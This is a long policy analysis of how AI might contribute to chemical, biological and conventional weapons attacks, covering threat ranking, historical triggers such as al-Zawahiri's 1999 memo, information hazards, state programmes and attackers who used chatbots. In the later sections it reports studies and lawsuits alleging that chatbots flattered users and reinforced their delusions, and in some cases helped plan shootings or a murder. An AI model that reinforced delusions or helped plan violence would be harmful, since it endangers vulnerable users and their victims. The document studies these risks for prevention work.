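### Which weapons should developers worry about?

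Published work on AI and CBRN weapons has focused on biology, particularly on a lone attacker using a contagious virus. GovAI chose to model an epidemic partly because it could kill more than 100,000 people, which few other attacks could. But GovAI says anthrax and state programmes need separate analyses.

In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, a TIME article, security specialists Hersman and Nelson (2026) complain that AI safety work relies too heavily on the scenario of a "lone wolf virus terrorist". They want more attention to states, terrorist groups and attacks that are less apocalyptic but more probable. Some companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic, but give no details about chemical weapons or improvised explosives.

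Their best argument is that a test for one type of weapon can't replace a test for another. Making a chemical weapon involves different steps from making a virus, so a model that gives little help with one might give a lot with the other. They also warn that somebody who uses AI to explore a chemical or explosive attack may be practicing for a later biological one. That is possible, but in the known cases plotters more often moved in the opposite direction. Aum Shinrikyo turned to chemical weapons after its biological attacks failed, and the plotters in START's data moved from CBRN weapons to conventional ones.

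In *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, 2026), Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, argues that terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives, so the most likely violent misuse of AI is to make such attacks more effective. He points to recent attackers who consulted chatbots, and asks developers to give conventional threats similar importance to CBRN weapons.

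Brobst compares pairs of attacks to show what better information could do. The Boston Marathon bombers killed 5 people by his count, while the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168. The San Bernardino attackers killed 14, while Islamic State's attackers in Paris killed 130. He attributes the differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, which AI can help with. But the San Bernardino attackers were a married couple, while the Paris attackers were a larger team backed by an organisation. AI might have improved the couple's plan, but it couldn't have supplied more attackers.

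The dispute is partly about whether to rank threats by how likely they are or by how much harm they would do. Multiplying the two gives a common scale:

added deaths = attempts × rise in chance of success × deaths per success

The numbers in this table are invented and purely illustrative.

| Weapon | Attempts a year | Rise in chance of success due to AI | Deaths per success | Added deaths a year |
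|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 200 | 5 percentage points | 20 | 200 |
| Chemical weapon | 5 | 10 percentage points | 50 | 25 |
| Contagious pathogen | 0.05 | 2 percentage points | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

In this example, AI adds ten successful bombings a year and one epidemic every thousand years. Bombings would be far more likely, as Brobst argues, but an epidemic would still be the greater danger, as developers believe. Most decades would have no such epidemic, so the developers' efforts to prevent one would seem wasted.

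The ranking depends heavily on how often attackers would try to use a pathogen. If attempts were ten times rarer, they would add 100 deaths a year, fewer than explosives. The number of attempts depends on how many people want an epidemic and would work to cause one, which is among the hardest numbers to estimate. GovAI estimates that between 0.03 and 3 per million capable PhDs would try each year. Someone who thinks attackers' aims will keep them from using pathogens can reasonably rank explosives first, but anyone who believes only difficulty has stopped them should worry more about pathogens.

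GovAI's estimates suggest that AI would add more deaths by helping people use pathogens than by helping them carry out conventional attacks. It expects lone actors to cause an average of 2,000 epidemic deaths a year without AI coaching and 14,000 with it. The six experts and five professional-standard forecasters who reviewed its work gave a median estimate of 8,000 deaths a year with AI. If conventional terrorism kills thousands of people a year, as Breaking Defense reports, AI would probably have to at least double that toll to add as many deaths as GovAI expects it to add through epidemics. But GovAI's 90 per cent range with AI coaching runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, AI could do more harm by modestly improving the skills of ordinary bombers.

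Safeguards also differ in how much they hinder legitimate users. Few people need detailed help making a dangerous virus, so refusing it inconveniences hardly anyone. Brobst wants stronger safeguards on translating technical manuals for conventional weapons and designing replacement parts. Those requests are harder to distinguish from ordinary translation and engineering work, so a rule strict enough to stop a terrorist would also stop many translators and engineers.

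Testing doesn't impose that burden on users, so developers can test separately whether their models help with chemical weapons, as Hersman and Nelson ask, even if they still consider an epidemic the greater danger.

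## Events that turn a motive into an attempt

A person can hate humanity for ten years, and believe a pathogen is the ideal weapon against it, without doing anything. If he then starts work on a weapon, analysts will want to know what changed. An event triggered the pursuit of a weapon if it came before he started, he responded to it, and he would probably have started later or not at all without it. A dramatic event shortly before an attack does not necessarily meet this test.

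Checking the dates rules out events that attackers use only afterwards as a justification. Looking for evidence of a response, such as a letter or a sudden change in a group's spending, rules out events that came at the right time but did not matter to the people concerned.

What would have happened without the event is the hardest part to judge, because no one can observe it. An analyst can look for a plan that lay idle until the event, or for a similar group that missed the event and never acted. It also matters whether the attempt would otherwise have happened later or not at all. An event adds one attempt to a decade's total if the attempt would never have happened without it. It adds little if it only brings an attempt forward by six months, unless the police would have caught the person in the meantime.

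### Threats, defeats and grievances

A group that expects the police to destroy it may use a weapon while it still can. Aum Shinrikyo was expecting police raids when it attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin on 20 March 1995. The expected raids qualify as a trigger for that attack, but they can't have triggered the cult's pursuit of chemical weapons, which had begun by the summer of 1993.

The same kind of threat may end the work of a group that has no weapon yet. The American invasion of Afghanistan forced al-Qaeda to abandon its laboratory near Kandahar. *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2009) reports that Yazid Sufaat, who ran the laboratory, then moved to Indonesia and tried to start again. He approached an associate's relative who worked in the microbiology division of an Indonesian institute, but the man refused to cooperate.

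The failure of a peaceful strategy can also push a group towards violence. In February 1990 Aum's candidates lost badly in a parliamentary election, and that spring the cult made its first attempts to spread a biological agent. But even a failed attempt takes time to prepare, so some of the work may have started before the vote. If so, the defeat hastened the programme but didn't start it.

A leader's order can trigger an attempt by his followers, but it only shows the leader's own intent, and an analyst still has to find out what changed his mind. Leaders can also call an attempt off. According to a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, Osama bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, cancelled a planned attack in New York for "something better", and there is no evidence that al-Qaeda's leaders thought crude poisons suitable for attacking the United States. Al-Zawahiri's ambition therefore led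 him to cancel a small attack, but would hardly have led him to cancel a large one.

For a lone attacker, the event is more likely to be a personal loss or humiliation. The two insiders with the best-known grievances don't clearly fit this pattern. Mitsuru Suzuki, the Japanese doctor, had a lasting resentment, but that is a motive, and identifying a trigger would require knowing what happened just before he first infected somebody. If Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters, as the FBI concluded, his trigger may have been the September 11 attacks. They came just before the first letters and could have persuaded him that the country would be easily frightened and would blame somebody else.

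### Recruits and examples

Al-Qaeda decided to pursue a weapon before it looked for a specialist, so recruiting one did not trigger the attempt, although the arrival of a skilled recruit does speed up the work. Al-Zawahiri wrote in April 1999 that finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to proceed, and a search of educational institutions was urged in a message that June. Through the search, al-Qaeda found Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist, who sent back letters complaining that he had too little money. Al-Zawahiri was unhappy with his results and attitude and dropped him in 2000. Sufaat came next, after al-Qaeda asked an allied group in South-East Asia to find somebody.

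Both men were enabling conditions, because al-Qaeda wanted the weapon before it had heard of either. A recruit would be a trigger if the group had no such plan until he arrived, perhaps because he proposed the weapon. Similarly, a chatbot might trigger an attempt by someone who had never considered the weapon until it came up in conversation.

Attackers also learn from other attacks. George Tenet, who ran the CIA from 1997 to 2004, wrote that al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after Aum's subway attack. An epidemic could have the same effect by showing how much harm a disease can do, as COVID-19 did worldwide. START's data show no wave of attempts after COVID-19, which is mildly reassuring, although researchers could easily miss one person working alone.

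### Al-Zawahiri's memo

The best historical evidence that a weapon's apparent ease can start a programme comes from a computer that al-Qaeda apparently used. Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought two computers in Afghanistan in late 2001. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that they had been stolen from al-Qaeda's central office in Kabul the night before the city fell, and that al-Zawahiri had been the main user of one of them (quoted in ArtsJournal, 2004). The Taipei Times (2002) reported that an American intelligence official had confirmed that al-Qaeda had apparently used a computer the *Journal* had bought.

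The computer contained a message dated 15 April 1999 from al-Zawahiri to Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military commander. Al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only when "the enemy" drew attention to them by repeatedly expressing concern that "they can be produced simply with easily available materials". The passage also appears in a book by the journalist Peter Bergen, excerpted on the website 911plus, and in many other works. All these sources took it from the same computer, so they count as one piece of evidence.

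The dates in Pita and Gunaratna's article help to test al-Zawahiri's explanation.

- **Early 1990s.** Al-Qaeda adopts a formal structure that includes a committee on weapons of mass destruction.
- **March 1995.** Aum attacks the Tokyo subway. Tenet dates al-Qaeda's interest from this attack.
- **November 1997.** William Cohen, the US defence secretary, holds up a bag of sugar on television and says that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the people in Washington.
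- **1998.** Bin Laden declares that acquiring weapons of mass destruction is a religious duty.
- **15 April 1999.** Al-Zawahiri writes to Atef.
- **May 1999.** The two men start a chemical and biological programme with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

The warnings came before the programme of May 1999, so they could have prompted it. It is less clear whether they came before al-Qaeda's interest in such weapons. Al-Qaeda had a committee on the subject and so had presumably heard of them, although the committee and bin Laden's declaration may have been mainly about nuclear weapons.

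The evidence of a response is unusually good because al-Zawahiri was writing privately to his colleague Atef, a month before they began the work, and not trying to impress the public. But he may have been trying to persuade Atef, and he listed other attractions besides ease. He thought the weapons were as destructive as nuclear ones and hard to defend against. The tiny budget suggests that both men believed the work would be simple.

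It is much harder to say what al-Qaeda would have done without the warnings. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that al-Zawahiri may have had Cohen's broadcast in mind, and mention a claim that somebody found a photograph of it in Afghanistan. Tenet's explanation could also be true, because an attack can show that a weapon is possible while officials' warnings make it sound easy. Outsiders also know very little about what other leaders thought. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda’s WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* notes that open sources contain almost nothing about the group's internal discussions, apart from a manuscript by a man said to have sat on its ruling council.

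Al-Qaeda already wanted to kill Americans in large numbers and had the money and patience to consider many ways of doing it. It would probably have turned to biological weapons eventually, even without the warnings. The warnings probably brought the programme forward and affected the choice of weapon, but they gave poor guidance about the work. Cohen's figure was greatly exaggerated, and within months al-Zawahiri thought the first efforts had wasted time and money.

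### Could warnings about AI do the same?

Batalis (2023), in *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wrote that the mere perception that a chatbot lowers barriers could matter if it draws in people who had assumed biological weapons were out of their reach. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, similarly argued that if AI laboratory assistants make difficult laboratory work seem more achievable, more people may try it, making it more likely that someone succeeds.

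The argument is plausible, but neither writer names anybody who has behaved this way. Batalis supports the point with a press headline about chatbots designing bioweapons for criminals within years, which shows that the claim was circulating, but not that anyone acted on it. Sandbrink calls many of the risks in his article speculative. GovAI's assumption that AI coaching would lead more novices to try is also a judgement. Al-Zawahiri's message therefore remains the closest thing to a documented case, and it concerns a large organisation already at war with the United States.

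An announcement about AI differs from Cohen's broadcast in one way that could make an attempt more likely and another that could make it less likely. Al-Zawahiri read that the weapons were easy to make, then had to spend a year or more looking for specialists. Someone who reads that a chatbot can do a virologist's job learns of an apparent specialist he can consult immediately. But he may also read that the company blocks requests for help with weapons and watches for people who make them, which could deter him.

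The warning's accuracy also matters. An exaggerated warning may prompt more attempts without making any of them more likely to succeed. Some of the people it prompts would waste months on a weapon they couldn't make, and the police might catch them. A few might otherwise have carried out a shooting or a bombing. That doesn't justify exaggerating, because a failed attempt can still hurt people and someone who has spent a year on one weapon may turn to another. An accurate warning about a capable model is more dangerous in one respect, because the people it attracts would be more likely to succeed.

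Despite this, there is a good case for publishing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people would attempt an attack over a decade and that each has a 5 per cent chance of success:

10 × 0.05 = 0.5 successful attacks

A public warning prompts two more people to try, but also leads governments and companies to adopt safeguards that cut the chance of success to 3 per cent:

12 × 0.03 = 0.36 successful attacks

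Here the warning does more good than harm. If the safeguards cut the chance of success only to 4.5 per cent, the expected number of successful attempts would rise to 0.54, and it would have been better not to give the warning. If a warning leads to a fifth more attempts, the chance of success has to fall by at least a sixth for the warning not to do net harm.

A company could instead warn governments privately and get some of the same safeguards without the publicity. That works well for a flaw that one company can fix, but badly when the remedy requires a new law or changes at hundreds of laboratories and suppliers. Private warnings are also hard to check, because people outside the company can't dispute a claim they have never seen. Sandbrink wrote about speculative risks partly so that other researchers could collect evidence on whether they were real. A company would also find it easier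 to ignore its models' dangers if it could keep them confidential.

Biology researchers have argued about this for years under the name "information hazards", meaning harm that can come from spreading true information. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) recommend thinking about the hazard before doing the research, considering how much the result would help both good and bad actors, and disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish tried to work out principles for deciding when discussing biological risks does more harm than good. They treat this partly as a coordination problem and ask readers to know about the "unilateralist's curse", in which many people can each release a piece of information, so the least worried person decides for everybody. One careful company's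 silence would achieve little if its competitors, former employees and the newspapers were all discussing the same information.

Al-Zawahiri's message suggests that public warnings should avoid saying the weapons are simple to make. That claim caught his attention, and it is rarely necessary in a warning. A company can report that its model passed a danger threshold and describe its response in general terms. It can also truthfully say that the work remains difficult and that people who try are likely to fail or be caught. It doesn't need to publish which steps the model makes easier or describe an imaginary amateur who succeeds at home. A dull announcement may get less attention from legislators, which is a real drawback, but the company can share the details privately with the people who need to act on them.

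### Can a chatbot strengthen a violent belief?

News about AI might persuade someone that they could build a weapon. Talking to a chatbot could also strengthen the motive by making a person more certain of a belief that justifies violence.

Two papers from 2026 examine how conversations with chatbots sustain delusions. *The Dynamics of Delusion* models false beliefs as passing back and forth between user and chatbot. A user's message can influence the chatbot's reply (belief mirroring), and the reply can influence what the user writes next (belief reinforcement). The chatbot's earlier replies also influence its later ones, and this was the strongest of the pathways that kept delusional content going.

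The result suggests that both sycophancy and consistency can lead chatbots to reinforce false beliefs. Most public discussion blames sycophancy, their habit of agreeing with the user. But a chatbot that has once endorsed a false belief also tends to keep endorsing it, which strengthens the user's belief further. If so, training chatbots to agree less with users would leave part of the problem in place. The researchers think this reinforcement could make people more preoccupied with a belief and more convinced of it, turning a harmless odd idea into a clinical delusion. That is an interpretation, and it applies most clearly to people who were already vulnerable.

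*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) draws on conversations from people who reported that chatbots had harmed them. The chatbots often acknowledged suicidal or violent thoughts, as a good counsellor would, without necessarily approving of them. Many of the participants had come to believe that the chatbot was conscious or had superhuman powers. In some transcripts, talk about these beliefs seemed to feed delusions about AI developers, including one that OpenAI was committing genocide. Someone who believed that might well feel justified in attacking the company.

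The researchers also found that conversations with certain conversational tactics were twice as long as those without them. They suspect that the tactics encourage excessive use, but the link may exist, at least in part, because a longer conversation offers more chances for the tactics to appear. The participants all believed they had suffered harm. Their logs can show how such a conversation goes wrong, but not how often this happens or what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot.

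Neither paper follows anyone from a belief to an attack, and the public evidence on that consists mainly of lawsuits. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. The family of one victim, Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI in May 2026 (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim’s family alleges in new lawsuit*, CNN). They say that the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, exchanged thousands of messages with ChatGPT, that it "inflamed and encouraged" his delusions, and that it helped him plan. OpenAI says that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage illegal activity. Ikner has pleaded not guilty.

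Families of victims in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an attacker killed eight people in February 2026, have also sued. It is undisputed that OpenAI's staff had flagged the attacker's account internally and that the company did not alert the authorities. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised to the town in April. The apology is good evidence of a missed warning, but it doesn't establish that ChatGPT made the attacker more violent. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a third suit, which alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a plan for murdering him.

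These allegations come from people seeking damages, and the company answering them has a financial interest in disputing them. Both sides can quote selectively from thousands of messages. In May, OpenAI was facing at least ten suits from families who say that people harmed themselves or others after talking to ChatGPT, but that sequence alone doesn't show that ChatGPT contributed to the harm. In an invented example, 50 people commit mass shootings in a year and 60 per cent of people like them use chatbots. About 30 of the attackers would then leave chat histories behind even if chatbots had no effect on anyone, and some of those histories would contain violent thoughts that the attackers would have had anyway.

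Chat logs can provide better evidence, because they record what a person wrote and when. Evidence of influence would be strongest if someone mentioned a grievance in passing, the chatbot gave it a new and more threatening interpretation, and the person later repeated that interpretation as a reason to attack. It would be weak if the person already had a plan and the chatbot only answered questions. Those answers could still matter a great deal, but by enabling the attack rather than motivating it. In the Florida case, the family alleges that the chatbot did both, and a court would need to consider the two claims separately.

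Even when there is evidence that a chatbot influenced someone, it would often not be what triggered the attempt. Months of agreeable conversation would strengthen a motive gradually, and something else might still prompt the person to act. A single reply could be a trigger if the person started preparing right after it and had shown no sign of preparing before.

The evidence is even thinner for mass-casualty weapons. The attacks behind the Florida and Canadian suits were shootings, and the North Carolina plot had one intended victim. A delusional person may also struggle to sustain months of careful technical work. The more worrying possibility is a capable person with an extreme but coherent belief. Such a person would once have had to find other believers to encourage him, but can now discuss the subject with a chatbot for as long as he likes. Friends and fellow believers sometimes talk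 a person out of violence or report him, and a chatbot can do some of this too. Gold reports that OpenAI is training ChatGPT to recognise conversations that could lead to threats or real planning and to steer people towards help, and that human reviewers decide whether to refer flagged accounts to the authorities.

### The trouble with hindsight

After an attack, investigators nearly always find something in the attacker's past that could have prompted it. But the same kinds of events, such as the dismissal in the furniture company example, rarely lead to an attack. Religious movements that lose elections usually return to worship. Cohen's broadcast reached a national audience, but only a handful of men in Afghanistan are suspected of starting a weapons programme because of it.

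Even an event with a strong effect is a poor way to identify attackers. Suppose a country has 200 million adults, 20 of whom attempt an attack in a given year, and 10 of those 20 had recently lost a job. If 10 million adults lost a job over the same period, one in a million of them attempted an attack, compared with one in 19 million other adults. In this example, losing a job is associated with a nineteenfold higher risk. Yet police who investigated everyone who lost a job would investigate 999,999 people who had not attempted an attack for each one who had, wasting their time and treating millions of innocent people as suspects.

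Triggers are more useful for predicting attacks by people who already have both the wish and the means. Few groups resemble Aum in early 1995, which had a chemical weapon, had committed murders and had good reason to expect a police raid. Police planning to raid such a group should assume that news of the raid could prompt it to attack sooner, and should keep the plan secret or move quickly.

To find out which events prompt attempts, researchers would have to start with the event. For example, they could list every violent group that learned of a coming raid and count how many attacked before the raid.

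## Why governments would seek these weapons with AI help

Evidence about cults and loners is a poor guide to what governments will do. Terrorists who want a chemical or biological weapon have to hide from the police, while a government can use its own army and laboratories. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme employed 65,000 people at its peak. But a government also has cities, trade and armed forces that an enemy can attack in return, and its leaders usually want to stay alive and in power.

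*The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Poor Toulabi, 2021), a dissertation on government programmes between 1946 and 2010, found that most were far smaller than the Soviet one, with a dozen to a few hundred staff. It concludes that only the American and Soviet biological programmes aimed to kill on the scale of nuclear weapons and had the means to do it.

### What governments have wanted them for

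Iraq used chemical weapons to hold off a larger Iranian army in the 1980s. It also had a smaller biological programme, which officials later described as a "stopgap measure" to deter enemies until Iraq had a nuclear weapon. The white minority governments of Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe) and South Africa wanted to assassinate opponents and fight African nationalist guerrillas, so they had little use for a weapon that could devastate a city.

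Syria's purpose is less certain. When it acquired chemical weapons, it had a nuclear-armed rival and little unrest at home, which suggests it wanted to deter a stronger enemy.

| Country | Began seeking chemical weapons | Had them by | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1971 | 1983 | Surviving a war with a larger army |
| Rhodesia | 1976 | 1977 | Assassination and fighting insurgents |
| Syria | 1979 | 1985 | Probably deterrence |
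| South Africa | 1981 | 1987 | Assassination and fighting insurgents |

Governments may later use a weapon for something other than its original purpose. Iraq used chemical weapons against its own Kurdish and Shi'a population, and Syria's government used them in the civil war that began in 2011.

Another motive is to match a rival. A government with chemical weapons can threaten to reply in kind, and Poor Toulabi considers this an important reason why the main powers held back from chemical warfare in the Second World War. Suspecting that a rival has a weapon may be enough to prompt a government to seek one. In the 1980s American officials warned that as many as two dozen states had or were seeking chemical or biological weapons, but Poor Toulabi's evidence supports a much lower number. Libya's long-suspected biological programme turned out not to exist. A government that wrongly believes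 its rival is using AI to develop a weapon could start a programme of its own.

Governments nearly always keep these programmes secret, which weakens deterrence as a motive, because a weapon can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. Secrecy also denies them prestige, whereas most countries that acquired nuclear weapons announced it.

*Weapons of Mass Destruction, Strategic Deterrence, and Great Power Competition* (Bernstein, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) lists the purposes of such weapons for Russia and China as deterrence, regime survival, coercion of rivals and possibly support for conventional forces. The list also covers nuclear weapons, so it doesn't establish what either government would want from a biological weapon.

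### Are they a substitute for nuclear weapons?

Horowitz and Narang (2014), in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, tested the popular idea that governments settle for chemical or biological weapons when they can't get nuclear ones. They recorded which countries sought or had each kind of weapon each year from 1945 to 2000. They used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a country without a programme will start one in a given year. A hazard ratio of 2 means that countries with some characteristic, such as a nuclear programme, have twice the chance of countries without it, and a ratio of 0.5 means they have half. The fuller models also accounted for wealth, treaties, nuclear-armed allies, land borders and domestic unrest.

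They found that a country seeking one kind of weapon was generally more likely to start seeking another. Countries that already had nuclear weapons almost never started a chemical weapons programme, perhaps because nuclear weapons already met their needs.

Poor Toulabi offers a simpler explanation. In Horowitz and Narang's data, every country that acquired nuclear weapons already had chemical ones, so none could start seeking chemical weapons afterwards. He also argues that the data greatly exaggerate how many countries wanted these weapons, because they rely on American allegations that nobody could check. Horowitz and Narang counted 33 countries that had sought chemical weapons and 31 that had possessed them. Poor Toulabi compiled new data on chemical and biological programmes and reran the same models. The table gives hazard ratios for starting to seek chemical weapons.

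| Characteristic of the country | Horowitz and Narang | Poor Toulabi |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking nuclear weapons | 4.8 | 3.0 (not significant) |
| Has nuclear weapons | Almost 0 | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Seeking biological weapons | 8.3 | 62 |
| Belongs to the 1993 treaty banning chemical weapons | 0.8 (not significant) | 0.09 |

The new results remove the main statistical support for the substitution theory, but they don't refute it. Very few countries have sought two kinds of weapon at once, so the estimates are imprecise. A rough calculation from Poor Toulabi's standard error gives a 95 per cent range of about 0.7 to 12 for the ratio of 3.0, so the effect could still be large.

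Histories of individual programmes are better evidence against the theory. Poor Toulabi knows of only two countries, Iraq and Israel, whose officials have said they wanted a chemical or biological weapon as a temporary alternative to a nuclear one. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had large chemical arsenals or programmes, even though they were the first three countries to build nuclear weapons. According to *Death Dust*, all three also tried to develop radiological weapons.

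Members of the treaty were about 90 per cent less likely to start a chemical programme. But the treaty itself may have had a smaller effect, because governments that don't want a weapon are the most willing to sign a treaty against it. South Africa began seeking biological weapons in 1981, even though it had ratified the treaty banning them in 1975.

### What starts a programme

The best-supported trigger is a rival getting ahead. Poor Toulabi examined 14 cases of countries starting to seek chemical weapons, and in eight of them a long-standing rival already had them. Iran, for example, began its programme in 1985, during its war with Iraq, which had chemical weapons by 1983 and used them in that war.

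Two of the eight are doubtful. In 1988, the year of France's supposed start, it gave up its weapons and continued only with research. Egypt's second start, in 1974, also came in the year it gave up possession. Without these two, a rival had chemical weapons in six of 12 cases. Poor Toulabi compared countries that started programmes with countries that ended them, so his analysis can't show how many others faced an armed rival and never responded.

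A threat to the regime is another possible trigger. Serious unrest preceded four of the 14 programme starts, including those in Rhodesia, South Africa and Chile under Augusto Pinochet. Yet in the hazard models, unrest made no clear difference to chemical programmes, and countries with more unrest were less likely to start biological programmes. Both results could be right, because riots and strikes are common and rarely lead to a weapons programme, but they may matter a great deal to the few governments already willing to poison their opponents.

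It is harder to tell whether military defeat prompts governments to seek these weapons. Iraq used huge quantities of chemical weapons after Iran forced it onto the defensive, but it had been seeking them since 1971. The setback therefore did not start the programme, though it may well have prompted Iraq to use the weapons.

Syria may have sought chemical weapons partly because it lost an ally. Egypt had fought Israel alongside Syria in 1973, but made peace with Israel in 1979. Poor Toulabi dates the start of Syria's chemical programme to the same year. The timing fits, but it doesn't show that Syria's leaders were responding to the treaty. His hazard models offer indirect evidence that allies matter, since countries with a nuclear-armed ally were about 60 per cent less likely to start seeking biological weapons. He found no such effect for chemical weapons, and his models didn't measure the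 effect of losing an ally.

Governments sometimes say in advance what would prompt them to build a weapon. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes a Yugoslav general who warned that his country would acquire nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. Yugoslavia had none, but its nuclear facilities made the threat more believable. A government with very capable AI systems might make similar threats about other weapons.

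### Which governments would gain from AI?

Programmes with money and basic laboratories but too few specialists, like those Karnofsky worries about, probably have the most to gain from AI help. Advanced programmes already have experts, and the poorest governments would need much more than advice.

Biological programmes have more room for improvement than chemical ones. By Poor Toulabi's dates, ten of the 12 countries that began seeking chemical weapons obtained them, while only two of seven attempts at biological weapons are known to have succeeded. (These figures leave out the American and Soviet programmes, which began earlier.) Difficulty doesn't explain all the failures, since France dropped its biological work as its priorities moved towards nuclear weapons. But Iraq abandoned its first biological programme in 1978 after four years of poor management and little progress. Better technical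 advice might have rescued it if the managers had followed it.

Iraq's chemical programme shows that making such weapons takes many workers besides experts. It employed 1,500 to 2,000 people between 1981 and 1991, including about 60 specialists with doctorates, 200 engineers and 600 equipment operators. An AI system that replaced all 60 specialists would have cut the staff by only 3 or 4 per cent. But those specialists were probably the hardest people to find, and secrecy is easier to maintain with fewer experts. South Africa's two main laboratories had about 160 technical employees, only a few of whom knew about the military work.

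Predictions about which governments can manage such projects may be unreliable. According to War on the Rocks, most academic theories implied that North Korea, a poor country under one man's rule, would never get a nuclear weapon.

James Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. This is weaker than finding that the model would help. Anthropic also warned that clearly ruling out its next danger threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible" under its existing approach. Part of the difficulty is that researchers can recruit 150 novices and give half of them a chatbot, but they can't run such a trial with government weapons programmes. Anthropic's present threshold, CB-2, refers to a well-funded team, which could be a government's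 or a private one.

In the RAND research agenda *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) think AI could give governments and other actors more sophisticated or destabilising weapons. They held five workshops with experts in AI safety and deterrence, and call for research on risk assessment, crisis management and deterrence. They also note that AI could improve detection and crisis response. The agenda identifies what needs study, so it is not evidence that any government has gained from AI.

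Refusals by a company's chatbot would probably hinder a government less than a loner, because a government can run an open-weight model on its own computers, train its own model, or try to steal one. Keeping a model's weights secure may therefore hinder governments more than training the model to refuse.

### Arming someone else

A government could also give a weapon, or help in making one, to an armed group so that the group does the killing and the government can deny involvement. But a captured member may talk, an intelligence service may intercept messages, and investigators may trace the material. If only a few countries could have supplied the weapon, they will quickly become suspects.

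The victim may not wait for proof before retaliating, either. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 mainly because of weapons programmes that Iraq had ended about a decade earlier. A government that arms terrorists has to consider what its enemies would do if they merely suspected it, especially after an attack that killed thousands.

The sponsor also loses control of the weapon. The group might attack the wrong target, sell the weapon or turn on the sponsor. Rhodesia's and South Africa's outgoing governments closed their programmes partly to keep the weapons from their successors, and leaders with that concern are unlikely to trust a militia with them.

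Fear of being identified deters small attacks less than large ones. Britain blamed Russia for the 2018 nerve agent attack on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. Russia denied responsibility, and the main penalties were sanctions and the expulsion of diplomats. A government that expects a similar response may consider an assassination worth the risk, but it could hardly expect such a mild response if it started an epidemic.

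AI could weaken this restraint. A government might give a group a specially trained model and some advice, which would leave less physical evidence than a finished weapon. If many groups could plausibly have made a weapon with a chatbot's help, investigators would also have more suspects, and the sponsor's denial would be easier to believe. But a group that can get expert help from AI has less need for a sponsor.

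### Should states or lone attackers come first?

One reason to focus on states first is their record. Iraq alone used more than 101,000 chemical munitions between 1981 and 1991, and no lone attacker has come close to causing as much harm. Governments can also keep trying for decades and replace anyone who leaves. Hersman and Nelson therefore have some grounds for complaining that AI safety work focuses too much on the lone terrorist with a virus.

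The usual reply is that governments are easier to deter than lone attackers. Iraq used chemical weapons against Iranians and Kurds, who could not retaliate in kind when the attacks began, but as far as anyone knows it didn't use them against the American-led coalition in 1991, probably partly because it feared retaliation. A loner who expects to die has no territory to lose, and nobody may know he exists until he attacks. He is much less likely than a government to succeed, but if AI removes most of that disadvantage, threats of punishment won't offset the added danger.

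But deterrence can fail against a dictator who is about to lose power, because he may have as little to lose as the loner. He may also already have the weapon.

Whether to give priority to lone attackers or to governments also depends on who is choosing. AI companies can do more about lone attackers, because refusing a request or blocking an account may stop someone who has no other source of expert help. Governments have spies, sanctions, inspectors and armies, which are better suited to dealing with other governments. Neither can treat the two problems as wholly separate, because a lone attacker may come from inside a state programme, as Bruce Ivins did if the FBI was right that he carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks.

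## Evidence of who asks AI systems for help

An AI company can refuse to help a lone attacker only if he asks. Some evidence about who asks has become public since the start of 2025, and its quality varies considerably.

Police and court records are the most informative source on individuals, because they link a conversation to a named person and to something that person did. But they cover only people who attacked or got caught, and a charge sheet gives only the prosecution's side. AI companies can search the conversations on their own services, but they decide how much to publish. Journalists have filled some of the gaps with help from insiders, but most of these insiders are anonymous, so outsiders can't easily check what they say. Researchers' tests are the least relevant here. A test by the US Government Accountability Office, which USA Today reported on 20 November 2026, shows what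 AI systems may answer but doesn't show who asks them for help.

### Attackers who used chatbots

| Who | Motive | Weapon class | Evidence of AI use | Did AI make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier, Las Vegas, January 2025 | A "wake up call" for the country | Explosives | Police statement | Probably very little |
| Clinic bomber, Palm Springs, May 2025 | Belief that not existing is best | Explosives | Federal charges | Unclear |
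| Jihadist cell, Delhi, November 2025 | Islamic law for India | Explosives | Charge sheet | Not shown |
| Islamic State | Jihadist | Mostly propaganda, some explosives | Opinion article | Unclear |
| Boko Haram, Nigeria | Jihadist | Explosives, vehicles | Second-hand reports of a study and a news story | Perhaps slightly |
| Doctor and two others, India, November 2025 | Jihadist, with a promise of high office | Toxin | Investigator's remark to a newspaper | Unclear, weapon unfinished |

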